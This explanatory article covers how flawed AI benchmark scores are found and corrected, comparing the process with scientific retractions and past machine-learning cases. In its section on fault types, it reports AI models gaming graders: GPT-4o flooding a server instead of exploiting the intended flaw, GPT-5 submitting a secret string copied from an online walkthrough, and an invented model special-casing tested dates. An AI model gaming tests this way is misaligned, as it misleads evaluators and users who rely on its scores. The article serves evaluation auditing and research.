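# Correcting published AI capability results after audits find flaws

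## What a published capability result is and how it can be wrong

A capability result is a published number or claim about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Most capability results are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. AI companies publish scores when they release a model, outside evaluators publish their own measurements, and the maintainers of leaderboards (public ranking tables) collect scores from many teams. Buyers use these results to choose products, and forecasters extrapolate from them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes coding scores as one input to the company's rating of the risk from a model's ability to act on its own. A score can also support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability argument is the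 part of a safety case meant to show that a model is too weak to cause a given harm.

Some published scores turn out to be wrong. To correct one, someone has to find the fault, work out how much it changed the score, and tell the people who relied on it. Shared rules for this work are recent. In early 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, was still collecting comments on a first draft of good practice for benchmark testing, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

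### From one task to a published score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 coding tasks, and one of them involves a calendar library that wrongly rejects 29 February as a date. The model receives a user's bug report and a copy of the library from before the bug was fixed. It works as an agent, meaning it acts in a loop of opening files, running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step. At the end it submits a patch, which is a list of changes to the code.

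A grader then decides whether the attempt passes. Graders can be tests, an answer key or a second model acting as judge. In this case the grader is two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the faulty library and pass once the programmers' own repair is applied, so they check that the bug is gone. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the repair, so they check that the patch hasn't damaged anything else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known benchmark of this type, *SWE-bench*, from real bug reports and repairs on the code-sharing site GitHub.

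The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, runs it and records the outcome. For each attempt, it starts a clean virtual computer, sends the instructions, stops the model when time runs out, and afterwards installs and runs the hidden tests. It also saves the trajectory, the full log of what the model did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes this evaluation harness from the agent harness or "scaffold", the prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent. In everyday use, "harness" covers both.

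Last, a script counts the passes. If the model passed 400 of the 500 tasks, the table shows its name and 80%.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a score as depending jointly on the model, the harness, the effort spent getting the model's best performance, the sample of tasks and any leaked answers, while leaderboards print only the model and the score. The missing details can affect the score considerably. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing the scaffold alone moved one model's result by up to 15% on a popular coding benchmark. It also notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of that benchmark's 500 tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems.

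Chance also affects scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Two properly conducted runs of the same model might therefore score 78% and 82%, and neither result would need a correction. A fault, by contrast, shifts the score for a reason that an auditor can identify and remove.

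### Five kinds of fault

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. Each fault below violates at least one of these conditions.

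| Fault | Invented example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task | A hidden test demands an exact error message that the bug report never mentions | Either way; down in this example |
| Leakage | The repaired calendar code was in the model's training data | Up |
| Reward hacking | The model adds an exception for the one date the tests check and leaves the faulty leap-year rule alone | Up |
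| Submitter cheating | A company ships its agent with a file of finished patches for the tasks | Up |
| Bug in the harness or analysis | The counting script records a lost network connection as a failed task | Either way; down in this example |

A task is broken if its instructions, environment or grader make a pass or fail uninformative. Zhu and colleagues found that broken tasks had made some scores far too low and others far too high. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section had stopped working because the live websites they used had changed. This made a leading open-source agent's score on that section 28 points too low. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules say cannot be changed. For these tasks, the grader checks only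 that the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them all.

Broken tasks are hard to spot from scores, since a task that every model fails may just be difficult. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 candidate tasks for a command-line benchmark, none of which had an honest pass, and reports that reviewers rejected many of them for ambiguity, faulty graders or similar defects. Anthropic goes further and treats a zero pass rate over many attempts by a leading model as most often a sign of a broken task. A zero pass rate is a sensible reason to investigate, but an auditor who examines only failed attempts will miss the faults that raised scores.

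Leakage means that answers reach the model when they should not. Leakage through training data that contains the test items or their solutions is usually called contamination. Answers can also reach the model during the test. In logs it reviewed in 2025, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking exercise and submitted the secret string printed in it. A trajectory can show that a model looked something up, but seldom what it saw in training. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) therefore splits a claim of contamination into three questions: whether the solutions were available for training, whether the model could reach them at run time, and whether the harness itself put them in front of the model. Applied to a set of public results, this approach found widespread exposure but fewer confirmed incidents, so a headline that calls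 a result "contaminated" may mean only that a leak was possible.

In reward hacking, a model uses a loophole to pass the grader without doing what the task's designers meant to measure. One of CAISI's tasks asked for an attack that used a particular security flaw to disable a server. OpenAI's GPT-4o flooded the server with random data instead, and passed because the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report such successes in 4.8% of CAISI's logs for the benchmark containing that task and 0.2% of its logs for a coding benchmark. Both figures are lower bounds. They also depend on CAISI's definition, which is based on what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing so.

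The line between reward hacking and leakage is unclear. When an agent finds a posted solution online, CAISI calls it "solution contamination", but the maintainers of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench call it reward hacking. Two organisations' counts of reward hacks may therefore include different kinds of behaviour.

Submitter cheating is done by the people who submit a result. Terminal-Bench's maintainers define it as any case in which a submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent task-specific information. The definition doesn't require bad intent. One company uploaded each task's test folder along with its agent and said it was an accident. The maintainers removed the entry and invited the company to submit again.

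Bugs in the harness or analysis can make a result wrong even when the tasks, the model and the submitter are all in order. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) records a coding task on which eight agents passed every test but the benchmark's software marked all eight as failures. Settings can also distort a result without any bug. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes one model's runs on Terminal-Bench under six levels of computing resources. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits, and the score was 6 points higher with no limits. Tripling the strictest allowance removed more than half of the errors but left the score about the same, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the extra memory began to help the model solve tasks, which made the test easier.

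A single result often has several faults. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific findings. A researcher at the company then found a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because the scaffold changed too, the 53-point rise can't be attributed to the grading errors alone.

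### How two large faults can nearly cancel

In the earlier example of an invented model with 400 passes out of 500, an audit finds that 30 of the passes were reward hacks and that 50 tasks were broken. The model had passed five of the broken tasks, none of them by reward hacking.

| Step | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 400 / 500 | 80% |
| Count the 30 hacks as failures | (400 − 30) / 500 = 370 / 500 | 74% |
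| Also remove the 50 broken tasks | (370 − 5) / (500 − 50) = 365 / 450 | 81.1% |

Removing the broken tasks raises the score because the model had passed only 10% of them, compared with 74% of the whole set. Removing any group of tasks raises the score if the model did worse on them than on the full set, and lowers it if the model did better.

The corrected figure is 1.1 points above the published one, which is less than the ordinary variation between runs. But 80 of the 500 marks (16%) were wrong or uninformative, so an unchanged total is not evidence that a benchmark was sound.

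The errors do not cancel out for every model. A second model could also score 80%, with the same five passes on broken tasks but no reward hacks. Its corrected score would be 395/450, or 87.8%, putting it almost seven points ahead of the first model instead of level with it. A partial audit can also mislead. Auditors who looked only for broken tasks would have given the first model 87.8% too, and auditors who looked only for reward hacks would have given it 74%.

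Evaluators need a rule for scoring hacked attempts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* mentions both discarding them and marking them as failures. In the example, marking the 30 hacked attempts as failures gives 370/500, or 74%, while discarding them gives 370/470, or 78.7%. A corrected score is hard to interpret unless its publisher states which rule they used.

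### The possible responses

Two of the responses, a regrade and a rerun, produce a new score. In a regrade, evaluators apply a corrected grader to stored attempts. If the tasks or their environment have changed, they need a rerun, in which the model makes new attempts. Every step in the example above was a regrade. If the benchmark's maintainers had instead rewritten the instructions for the 50 broken tasks and kept those tasks in the set, the old attempts at them would be useless, because the model had answered different instructions. In a rerun, the model could pass between 0 and 50 of them, so the final score would fall between 365/500 (73%) and 415/500 (83%).

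Regrading past attempts is cheap, but it is only possible if someone kept the records. SWE-bench's maintainers publish logs and trajectories for leaderboard entries, and CAISI points out that outsiders could later use these to measure the effect of a newly discovered loophole. Rerunning a model costs more. The 28,801 attempts behind *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* cost $105,933, or about $3.70 each. At that price, running a model once through 500 tasks would cost roughly $1,800. A rerun is also impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model.

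The remaining responses concern what the public sees:

- An **erratum** is a published notice that corrects part of a result and leaves the rest standing. For the invented model it would give the old and new scores and explain the 30 hacks and the 50 broken tasks.
- **Removal of an entry** takes one submission off a leaderboard. It suits submitter cheating, where the fault lies with one team and everyone else's scores remain valid.
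- A **new version** changes the benchmark itself. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, came with new time and memory limits, repaired tasks and fewer tasks overall, since its maintainers dropped those that models already solved reliably. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable.
- **Retirement** means that evaluators stop using or reporting a benchmark. The old scores stay on record, and retirement alone leaves open whether they were right when they appeared.
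- A **retraction** is a published notice that people should no longer rely on a result or recommendation. It reaches back to the original claim, as when OpenAI, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, withdrew its own advice to adopt a particular benchmark.

One fault may call for several of these corrections. A leaderboard's maintainers can regrade every entry and replace 80% with 81.1% in an afternoon, but without an erratum, anyone who copied the old figure into a forecast or safety case has no way to learn that it changed.

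## How other sciences correct published results

Scientific journals have been correcting published work for far longer than AI evaluators have. Many follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers that first issued retraction guidelines in 2009 and released a third version in September 2025. The guidelines advise editors but leave each decision to the journal. COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, stresses in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that COPE is not a regulator.

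### From a complaint to a notice

The process starts when someone doubts a published article. That person may be a reader, a rival researcher or a volunteer "sleuth" who searches the literature for faked data. In *Dealing with concerns about the integrity of published research* (2023), COPE advises journals to investigate concerns however they arrive, and to have a policy that sets a timeline for responding.

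The journal's editor then must judge whether readers can still rely on the article. The researchers' university or other employer is responsible for deciding whether they meant to deceive anyone. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, an editor with credible grounds to suspect misconduct should tell the employer early, but should not wait for its verdict before retracting a clearly unreliable article.

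Some researchers never answer an editor's questions. Few journals have the resources or the access to data to investigate on their own, as *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals* explains, so the editor may have to write to every co-author and to the institution's research integrity officer, if it has one.

After this process, the editor can take no action or publish one of three notices. The criteria below come from Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, an unofficial summary of COPE's advice by the ethics manager of a scientific society.

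| Notice | When an editor should publish it |
|---|---|
| Correction | A small error leaves the conclusions intact, and there is no link to misconduct |
| Expression of concern | The doubts are serious and credible but the evidence is inconclusive, for example because an institution is still investigating or the original data no longer exist |
| Retraction | There is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that misconduct such as plagiarism took place, or nobody can verify who wrote the article |

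Editors publish an expression of concern to warn readers about a paper while the facts are unsettled. COPE recommends one whenever an investigation is likely to take several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The editor can later withdraw it, replace it with a correction or retraction, or leave it in place permanently if the doubts can't be resolved.

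Retraction is not meant as a punishment, and COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) list honest error and naive mistakes alongside misconduct as reasons an article may be unreliable. *La retractación de artículos científicos* describes an option medical journals have for honest error. If a miscalculation changes the conclusions but the underlying research is sound, the editor can retract the article and publish a corrected version with an explanation of the error.

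COPE also says retraction notices should be free to read and give the reason. They may credit the person who found the problem, with that person's permission. The editor, not the publisher, makes the final decision unless the editor has a conflict of interest. COPE justifies giving editors this authority partly as a way to limit the influence of business interests.

The guidelines set no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose work has led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that journals should publish a notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract, which can now take many months. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely for a fixed limit.

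### Retraction rates and delays

Retractions are rare but increasing quickly. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, counted about 31,000 retracted works among more than 107 million published between 1992 and 2021. The rate for papers published in 2021 was 0.12%, and it had been doubling about every 5.6 years. Retractions reached a record of over 10,000 in 2023. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites an annual rate above 0.2% for 2022.

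Part of the increase comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated articles, which publishers sometimes retract by the hundred. Closer checking could also raise the rate, so the increase alone does not show that research is getting worse. A low rate in a field may mean only that nobody has looked for errors. Computer science's retraction rate is about 4.5 times the overall rate, but Venturini and colleagues warn that databases cover its conference papers inconsistently, which may inflate the figure.

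The median retraction comes about two years after publication. Some journals are much slower than others at handling complaints. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that one journal finished investigating 19 papers within two years and retracted 18 of them, while another resolved none of its 11 cases.

### Whether corrections reach later work

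A retraction notice appears on the faulty article, but by then other researchers may have built on it. Medicine has the best evidence on this because doctors rely on systematic reviews, which gather and assess the existing research on a question. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) checked 200,000 of these reviews and found 299 that had used at least one retracted paper-mill article. Of the 385 citations, 32% came after the retraction, including 13 that came more than 500 days after. Reviewers who cited an article after its retraction could have discovered the problem by checking. The other 68% of citations came before the retraction, so only a later warning could have helped.

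Such warnings seldom lead to action. Avenell and colleagues, quoted in *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?*, followed a group of trial reports affected by misconduct. By 2016 the reports had been cited in 1,158 publications, including 68 reviews, guidelines and clinical trials. The researchers judged that 13 of the reviews and guidelines would probably reach different findings without the affected trials. By 2018 only one of the 68 appeared to have been reassessed, which led to a correction.

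Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, measured how much difference such errors make. Their VITALITY study, published in the medical journal *The BMJ*, began with 1,330 randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance) that journals had retracted by November 2024. The median delay before retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter of the trials took more than seven years to be retracted.

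The team then searched 82,398 citations of these trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of them in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies into a single estimate. These reviews contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses. The researchers repeated each original calculation and reproduced the published result in 3,902 cases. They then removed the retracted trials and ran the calculations again.

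| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% (6.8–10.1%) |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2–17.9%) |
| At least one of these two changes | 20.6% (18.5–22.8%) |
| Both changes | 3.9% (2.5–5.2%) |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% (13.5–17.9%) |

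Removing the retracted trials changed the direction or significance of about one meta-analysis in five. Those that pooled few trials were the most likely to change, and in 5% of the original 4,095, every trial had been retracted, so no evidence remained. Some of the changes in significance probably have little to do with bad data, since removing any trial from a small pool makes the estimate less certain. This added uncertainty is a weaker explanation for results that reversed direction.

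To trace the effect on medical advice, Xu and colleagues selected the 218 meta-analyses with the most serious changes. In each, the direction of the effect had reversed, and the result had either gained or lost statistical significance or remained significant in the new direction. These meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 guidelines and similar documents had used evidence from those reviews.

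The figure of 157 counts guidelines exposed to the problem, whether or not their advice was wrong. One of the 68 reviews compared drugs for nausea after surgery. Using 19 trials, it found that nausea was more common with droperidol than with granisetron, but only three of those trials remained after retractions, and they showed no clear difference. A 2014 anaesthesia guideline cited the review but did not use that comparison. However, it called the safety of such drugs well established and referred to "valid meta-analyses", even though the review's comparison of dizziness between droperidol and a placebo relied entirely on retracted trials. The total may also be too low, because the search missed guidelines in other languages and those that cited the trials directly.

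Corrections sometimes change medical advice. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns* describes how guidance on the foetal pillow, a device used during Caesarean sections, was revised after the trial that dominated the evidence was retracted. Five years had passed since someone first raised concerns. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine also dropped a trial from its thyroid guideline and reversed its advice to prescribe a hormone to some infertile women, even though the journal had corrected the trial's report rather than retracting it.

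In 2026 Cochrane, which publishes more than 9,500 systematic reviews on health, introduced a system for finding retracted studies in its reviews. Staff check the studies in each review against a public database of retractions. If they find a match, they add a note to alert readers and ask the review's authors to work out how removing the study affects the review. An editor then decides whether the review is still reliable or should be retracted too. Cochrane does not consider why the study was retracted, because journals may leave the reason out of their notices on legal grounds.

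Just under 1% of the reviews included retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them*. In one test case, a 2016 review of fertility drugs, removing four retracted studies did not change the overall findings, and Cochrane published a note saying so. Readers can therefore tell whether a review has been checked.

Cochrane's editors decide case by case whether to retract a review that includes data from a retracted study. The people Cochrane consulted could not agree on how much of the data would have to come from such a study to justify retraction. Some thought 15% was enough, others wanted more than 50%, and others thought retraction would rarely be appropriate on these grounds alone.

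### A spreadsheet error in the debate about public debt

In medicine, people who rely on a result usually cite it in a document that others can search. Political use is harder to trace, as a case from economics shows. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which compared economic growth at different levels of public debt. The paper reported that in countries whose debt exceeded 90% of gross domestic product (GDP), median growth was about one percentage point lower than elsewhere and mean growth was several points lower. For the period since the Second World War, it reported mean growth of −0.1% a year in these countries.

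The 90% figure spread quickly. Konczal (2013), in *Shocking Paper Claims That Microsoft Excel Coding Error Is Behind The Reinhart-Rogoff*, quotes a budget plan by the Republican congressman Paul Ryan that called the study "conclusive empirical evidence". Hern (2013), in *Statistic cited to defend austerity partially based on Excel error*, reports that people in policy debates worldwide cited the claim that growth drops steeply once debt passes 90%. Reinhart and Rogoff had warned against reading their results this way in August 2010. They compared their threshold to a speed limit, since a crash does not go from unlikely at 54 miles an hour to nearly certain at 56.

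In April 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin of the University of Massachusetts Amherst published a critique based on the original spreadsheet, which they had obtained from Reinhart and Rogoff. They found that its averages left out the first five countries in its alphabetical list: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. They also objected that the study omitted several early postwar years for New Zealand and averaged countries without accounting for how many years of high debt each had experienced. They estimated that mean growth was 2.2% when debt was above 90% of GDP.

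Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error on the night they received the critique. In a statement reproduced in INET's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they called the error "sobering" but maintained that it did not significantly affect their central message. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they rejected the charges about data selection and weighting, and said that in public they had always relied on the median rather than the more extreme mean.

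Reinhart and Rogoff published a formal erratum, *Errata* (2013), on 5 May, less than three weeks after the critique. It lists each change and its effect on the results. The last column of the table below is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Postwar results after each change | Mean growth, debt 60–90% of GDP | Mean growth, debt above 90% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 2.8% | −0.1% | 2.9 points |
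| Five missing countries restored | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.2 points |
| Missing data for Spain and New Zealand added, one source for New Zealand's growth | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 points |
| Same additions, another source for New Zealand's growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.4 points |

The widely reported spreadsheet bug shifted the mean for high-debt countries by only 0.4 points. The treatment of New Zealand then moved it by another 0.7 or 1.7 points, depending on the source. The median, which the two economists preferred, was more stable. In the original paper, the median above the 90% line was 1.3 points lower than the median just below it. After the corrections, the gap was 1.0 or 0.4 points.

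Both sides could therefore find support in the corrected figures. The Washington think tank CEPR (2013) argued that the remaining difference in the critics' results was small and far from statistically significant. Reinhart and Rogoff pointed to other research linking high debt with slower growth, including an International Monetary Fund report.

The effect on policy is less clear. Neither the erratum nor the authors' replies mention a government that changed a budget or a debt target because of the correction. Politicians who had quoted the old figure did not have to withdraw it, and those who accepted the erratum could still cite the other studies to support the same policy. Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013) notes that this was not a retraction, so the original paper remained in the literature.

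### What AI evaluators can borrow

Separating reliability from blame would work just as well for AI scores. When a company uploaded test files along with its agent, Terminal-Bench's maintainers could remove the entry without deciding whether the upload was accidental. A leaderboard could also use expressions of concern, particularly for contamination that an auditor suspects but cannot confirm.

Permanent notices would be easy to copy too. The Reinhart and Rogoff erratum is a good example to follow, because it gives the old and new numbers side by side and separates the effect of the bug from the effect of disputed choices. It would also help to announce when a check changed nothing, as Cochrane does, because benchmark users also need to know which scores an audit has left unchanged.

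Tracing the work that depends on a score is harder. Cochrane can match retractions to reviews because scientific articles have permanent identifiers and a shared database records their retractions, but an AI score often reaches a forecast or a safety case as a bare number. Recalculating is easier if the records exist. Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained student volunteers to extract the data from published reviews, whereas a forecaster who keeps data and code can replace one score and rerun the analysis.

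Journal timescales would be far too slow for correcting AI capability results. Developers often replace a model within months, so a correction that took 21 months would arrive when few people still used the model, although the old score might remain in forecasts.

The larger difference is that many AI scores have no editor. A company that announces its own model's results is both author and publisher, so it decides whether to correct them. COPE tries to limit this sort of business influence by giving editors the final say. Leaderboard maintainers can act as editors for their own tables, but they cannot amend a company's launch announcement. Among the retracted trials in the VITALITY study, journals initiated 85% of the retractions and the trials' authors only 9%. Many of those cases involved suspected fraud, which few people report about themselves. Companies may be more willing to admit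 an honest bug, but the figures still give little reason to expect that developers will correct most faulty scores without outside pressure.

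## Corrections in machine learning from 2015 to 2024

Before developers began testing agents, most machine learning benchmarks were collections of pictures or questions with an answer key. Researchers trained a model on one part of the data and scored it on another, the test set, which the model was not supposed to have seen. Between 2015 and 2024, the best-known corrections came from people who had not published the original results.

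### Baidu and the ImageNet submission limit

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its yearly contest was then a leading measure of progress in image recognition. The organisers kept the correct labels for the test photographs on a private server. Each team could upload its system's guesses for scoring at most twice a week.

On 11 May 2015 the Chinese internet company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58% on ImageNet. AIwire (2015) gives rates of 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. Three days later the ImageNet organisers noticed irregularities in the server's records. According to their notice, ImageNet (2015), a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions since late November, including more than 40 over five days in March. The submission limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

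The server never revealed the answers, but a team could gain an advantage by seeing many scores. Suppose a team tests 200 versions of a system on 100,000 pictures, and each version has a true error rate of 4.8%. Chance alone would scatter the measured rates with a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points, and the luckiest version would show roughly 4.6%. If the team reported only that version, it would appear to beat an equally good rival that had tested once. The gain would be smaller in practice because versions of one system make many of the same mistakes. The organisers also pointed out that a team with extra access can use its test scores to choose which methods to develop next.

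The ImageNet challenge's organisers first announced the violation of their submission limit on 19 May, without naming the team. On 22 May they told Baidu's researchers that their results were not comparable with other teams' and asked them not to enter again for 12 months, which the press reported as a ban. The team apologised and added a note to its paper, "Deep Image", disclosing the number of submissions (VentureBeat, *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge*).

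Neither of the organisers' notices gives a corrected error rate. A corrected rate would have been hard to calculate, because discarding the extra submissions would not undo any design choices the team had based on them.

### Rebuilding the test sets

Baidu's team had broken a rule, but the whole field had been testing on the same pictures for years, so repeated testing might have inflated everyone's scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of pictures in ten categories.

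"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original methods as closely as possible. For ImageNet, the researchers took photographs uploaded in a similar period to the same website, Flickr, and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that paid students had done originally. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000, enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point.

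Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models barely changed, however, and on ImageNet the old and new scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that was one point ahead on the old pictures was about 1.11 points ahead on the new ones. If years of tuning to the old test set had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, since more tuning had gone into them, but they lost the least. This is good evidence against the most worrying kind of inflation, in which apparent progress is only adaptation to the test. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot rule out an effect that lowered every model's score by the same number of points.

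"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) favoured the explanation that accuracy fell on its new test pictures because they were slightly harder. It tested this with three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all drawn from the same pool of photographs. Every picture was correctly labelled, but the versions differed in how many of the crowd workers had recognised the object in each picture.

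| How the team chose the new pictures | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor data-cleaning decision shifted the average score by about 14 points, which is as large as the range of scores among nearly all the neural networks in the study.

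In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected the replication in the first row, showing that its matching was statistically biased because the team had estimated each picture's selection rate from a small number of workers. Adjusting for this bias explained all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in scores. The new test set was harder than intended, so the lower scores on it were not simply corrected versions of the old ones.

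### Wrong labels in ten test sets

Recht and colleagues removed mislabelled pictures from their new sets, and Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in the old ones in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they used a model's predictions to flag labels that were probably wrong. They then showed each flagged item to five crowd workers and counted an error if fewer than three agreed with the original label. By this test, about half of the flagged labels were errors.

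Across ten common test sets of images, text and sound, the average error rate was at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of sketches. ImageNet had 2,916 confirmed errors among 50,000 pictures, or about 6%.

These figures are minimums, because the crowd workers saw only flagged items. When experts examined a random sample of ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged, they judged 16% of the labels faulty, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. More than half of these additional faulty labels were on pictures to which two labels applied. The estimate therefore depends partly on whether an incomplete label counts as an error.

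Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled pictures alone. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th on those pictures, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes.

Part of this reversal follows from the set-up, because the old and new labels always differ on these pictures and a model cannot match both. The ImageNet comparison probably also favoured models similar to ResNet-50, such as ResNet-18, because ResNet-50 was used to flag the labels and suggest the corrected ones.

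The team estimated that ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 on correct labels if the share of correctable errors in the test set rose from about 3% to 9%. This estimate therefore matters more for companies that choose models using their own, messier data than for ImageNet's published ranking.

### Leakage in 17 scientific fields

In both image studies, the errors changed scores much more than rankings, but leakage can change which model ranks higher. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, studied research that uses a model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim. They collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that reported leakage in a total of 294 papers. The true number is probably higher, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

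One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether a patient was taking drugs for it. Another reported predicting gene mutations in new patients, but its training and test sets included images from the same patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They searched the literature systematically and found 124 papers, of which only 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and came with complete code and data. They checked all 12 and reran the analysis wherever they found an error.

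The four papers with leakage were the only ones that claimed the complex models were superior. All four had appeared in leading political science journals. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which let information from the test set into training. Two other teams had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had used variables that stood in for the outcome.

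The papers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leakage, the complex models had no advantage in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

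Another weakness besides leakage was that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that result.

To prevent further cases, they proposed that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage when publishing. They tried the questions on the four faulty papers and concluded that honest answers would have exposed each error. But they noted that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

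### Wrong answers in MMLU

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. It became a standard measure of language models' knowledge. Students had gathered the questions from free online sources, and software introduced many errors when copying them. For example, the last part of a question that ran over several lines might appear as the first answer option instead.

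In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each MMLU subject. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key named that option. The team published the 5,700 checked questions as MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of them were faulty. Because subjects differ in size, the team's estimate for the full test is lower, at 6.49%.

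Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. For one of them, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that the test did not include, and many law questions were based on American law without saying so.

Gema and colleagues report that removing the faulty questions changed the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. However, only 43 virology questions remained, so a single answer could move a model several places. The models in joint first place answered 40 correctly (93%), and those in fifth answered 39 correctly (91%).

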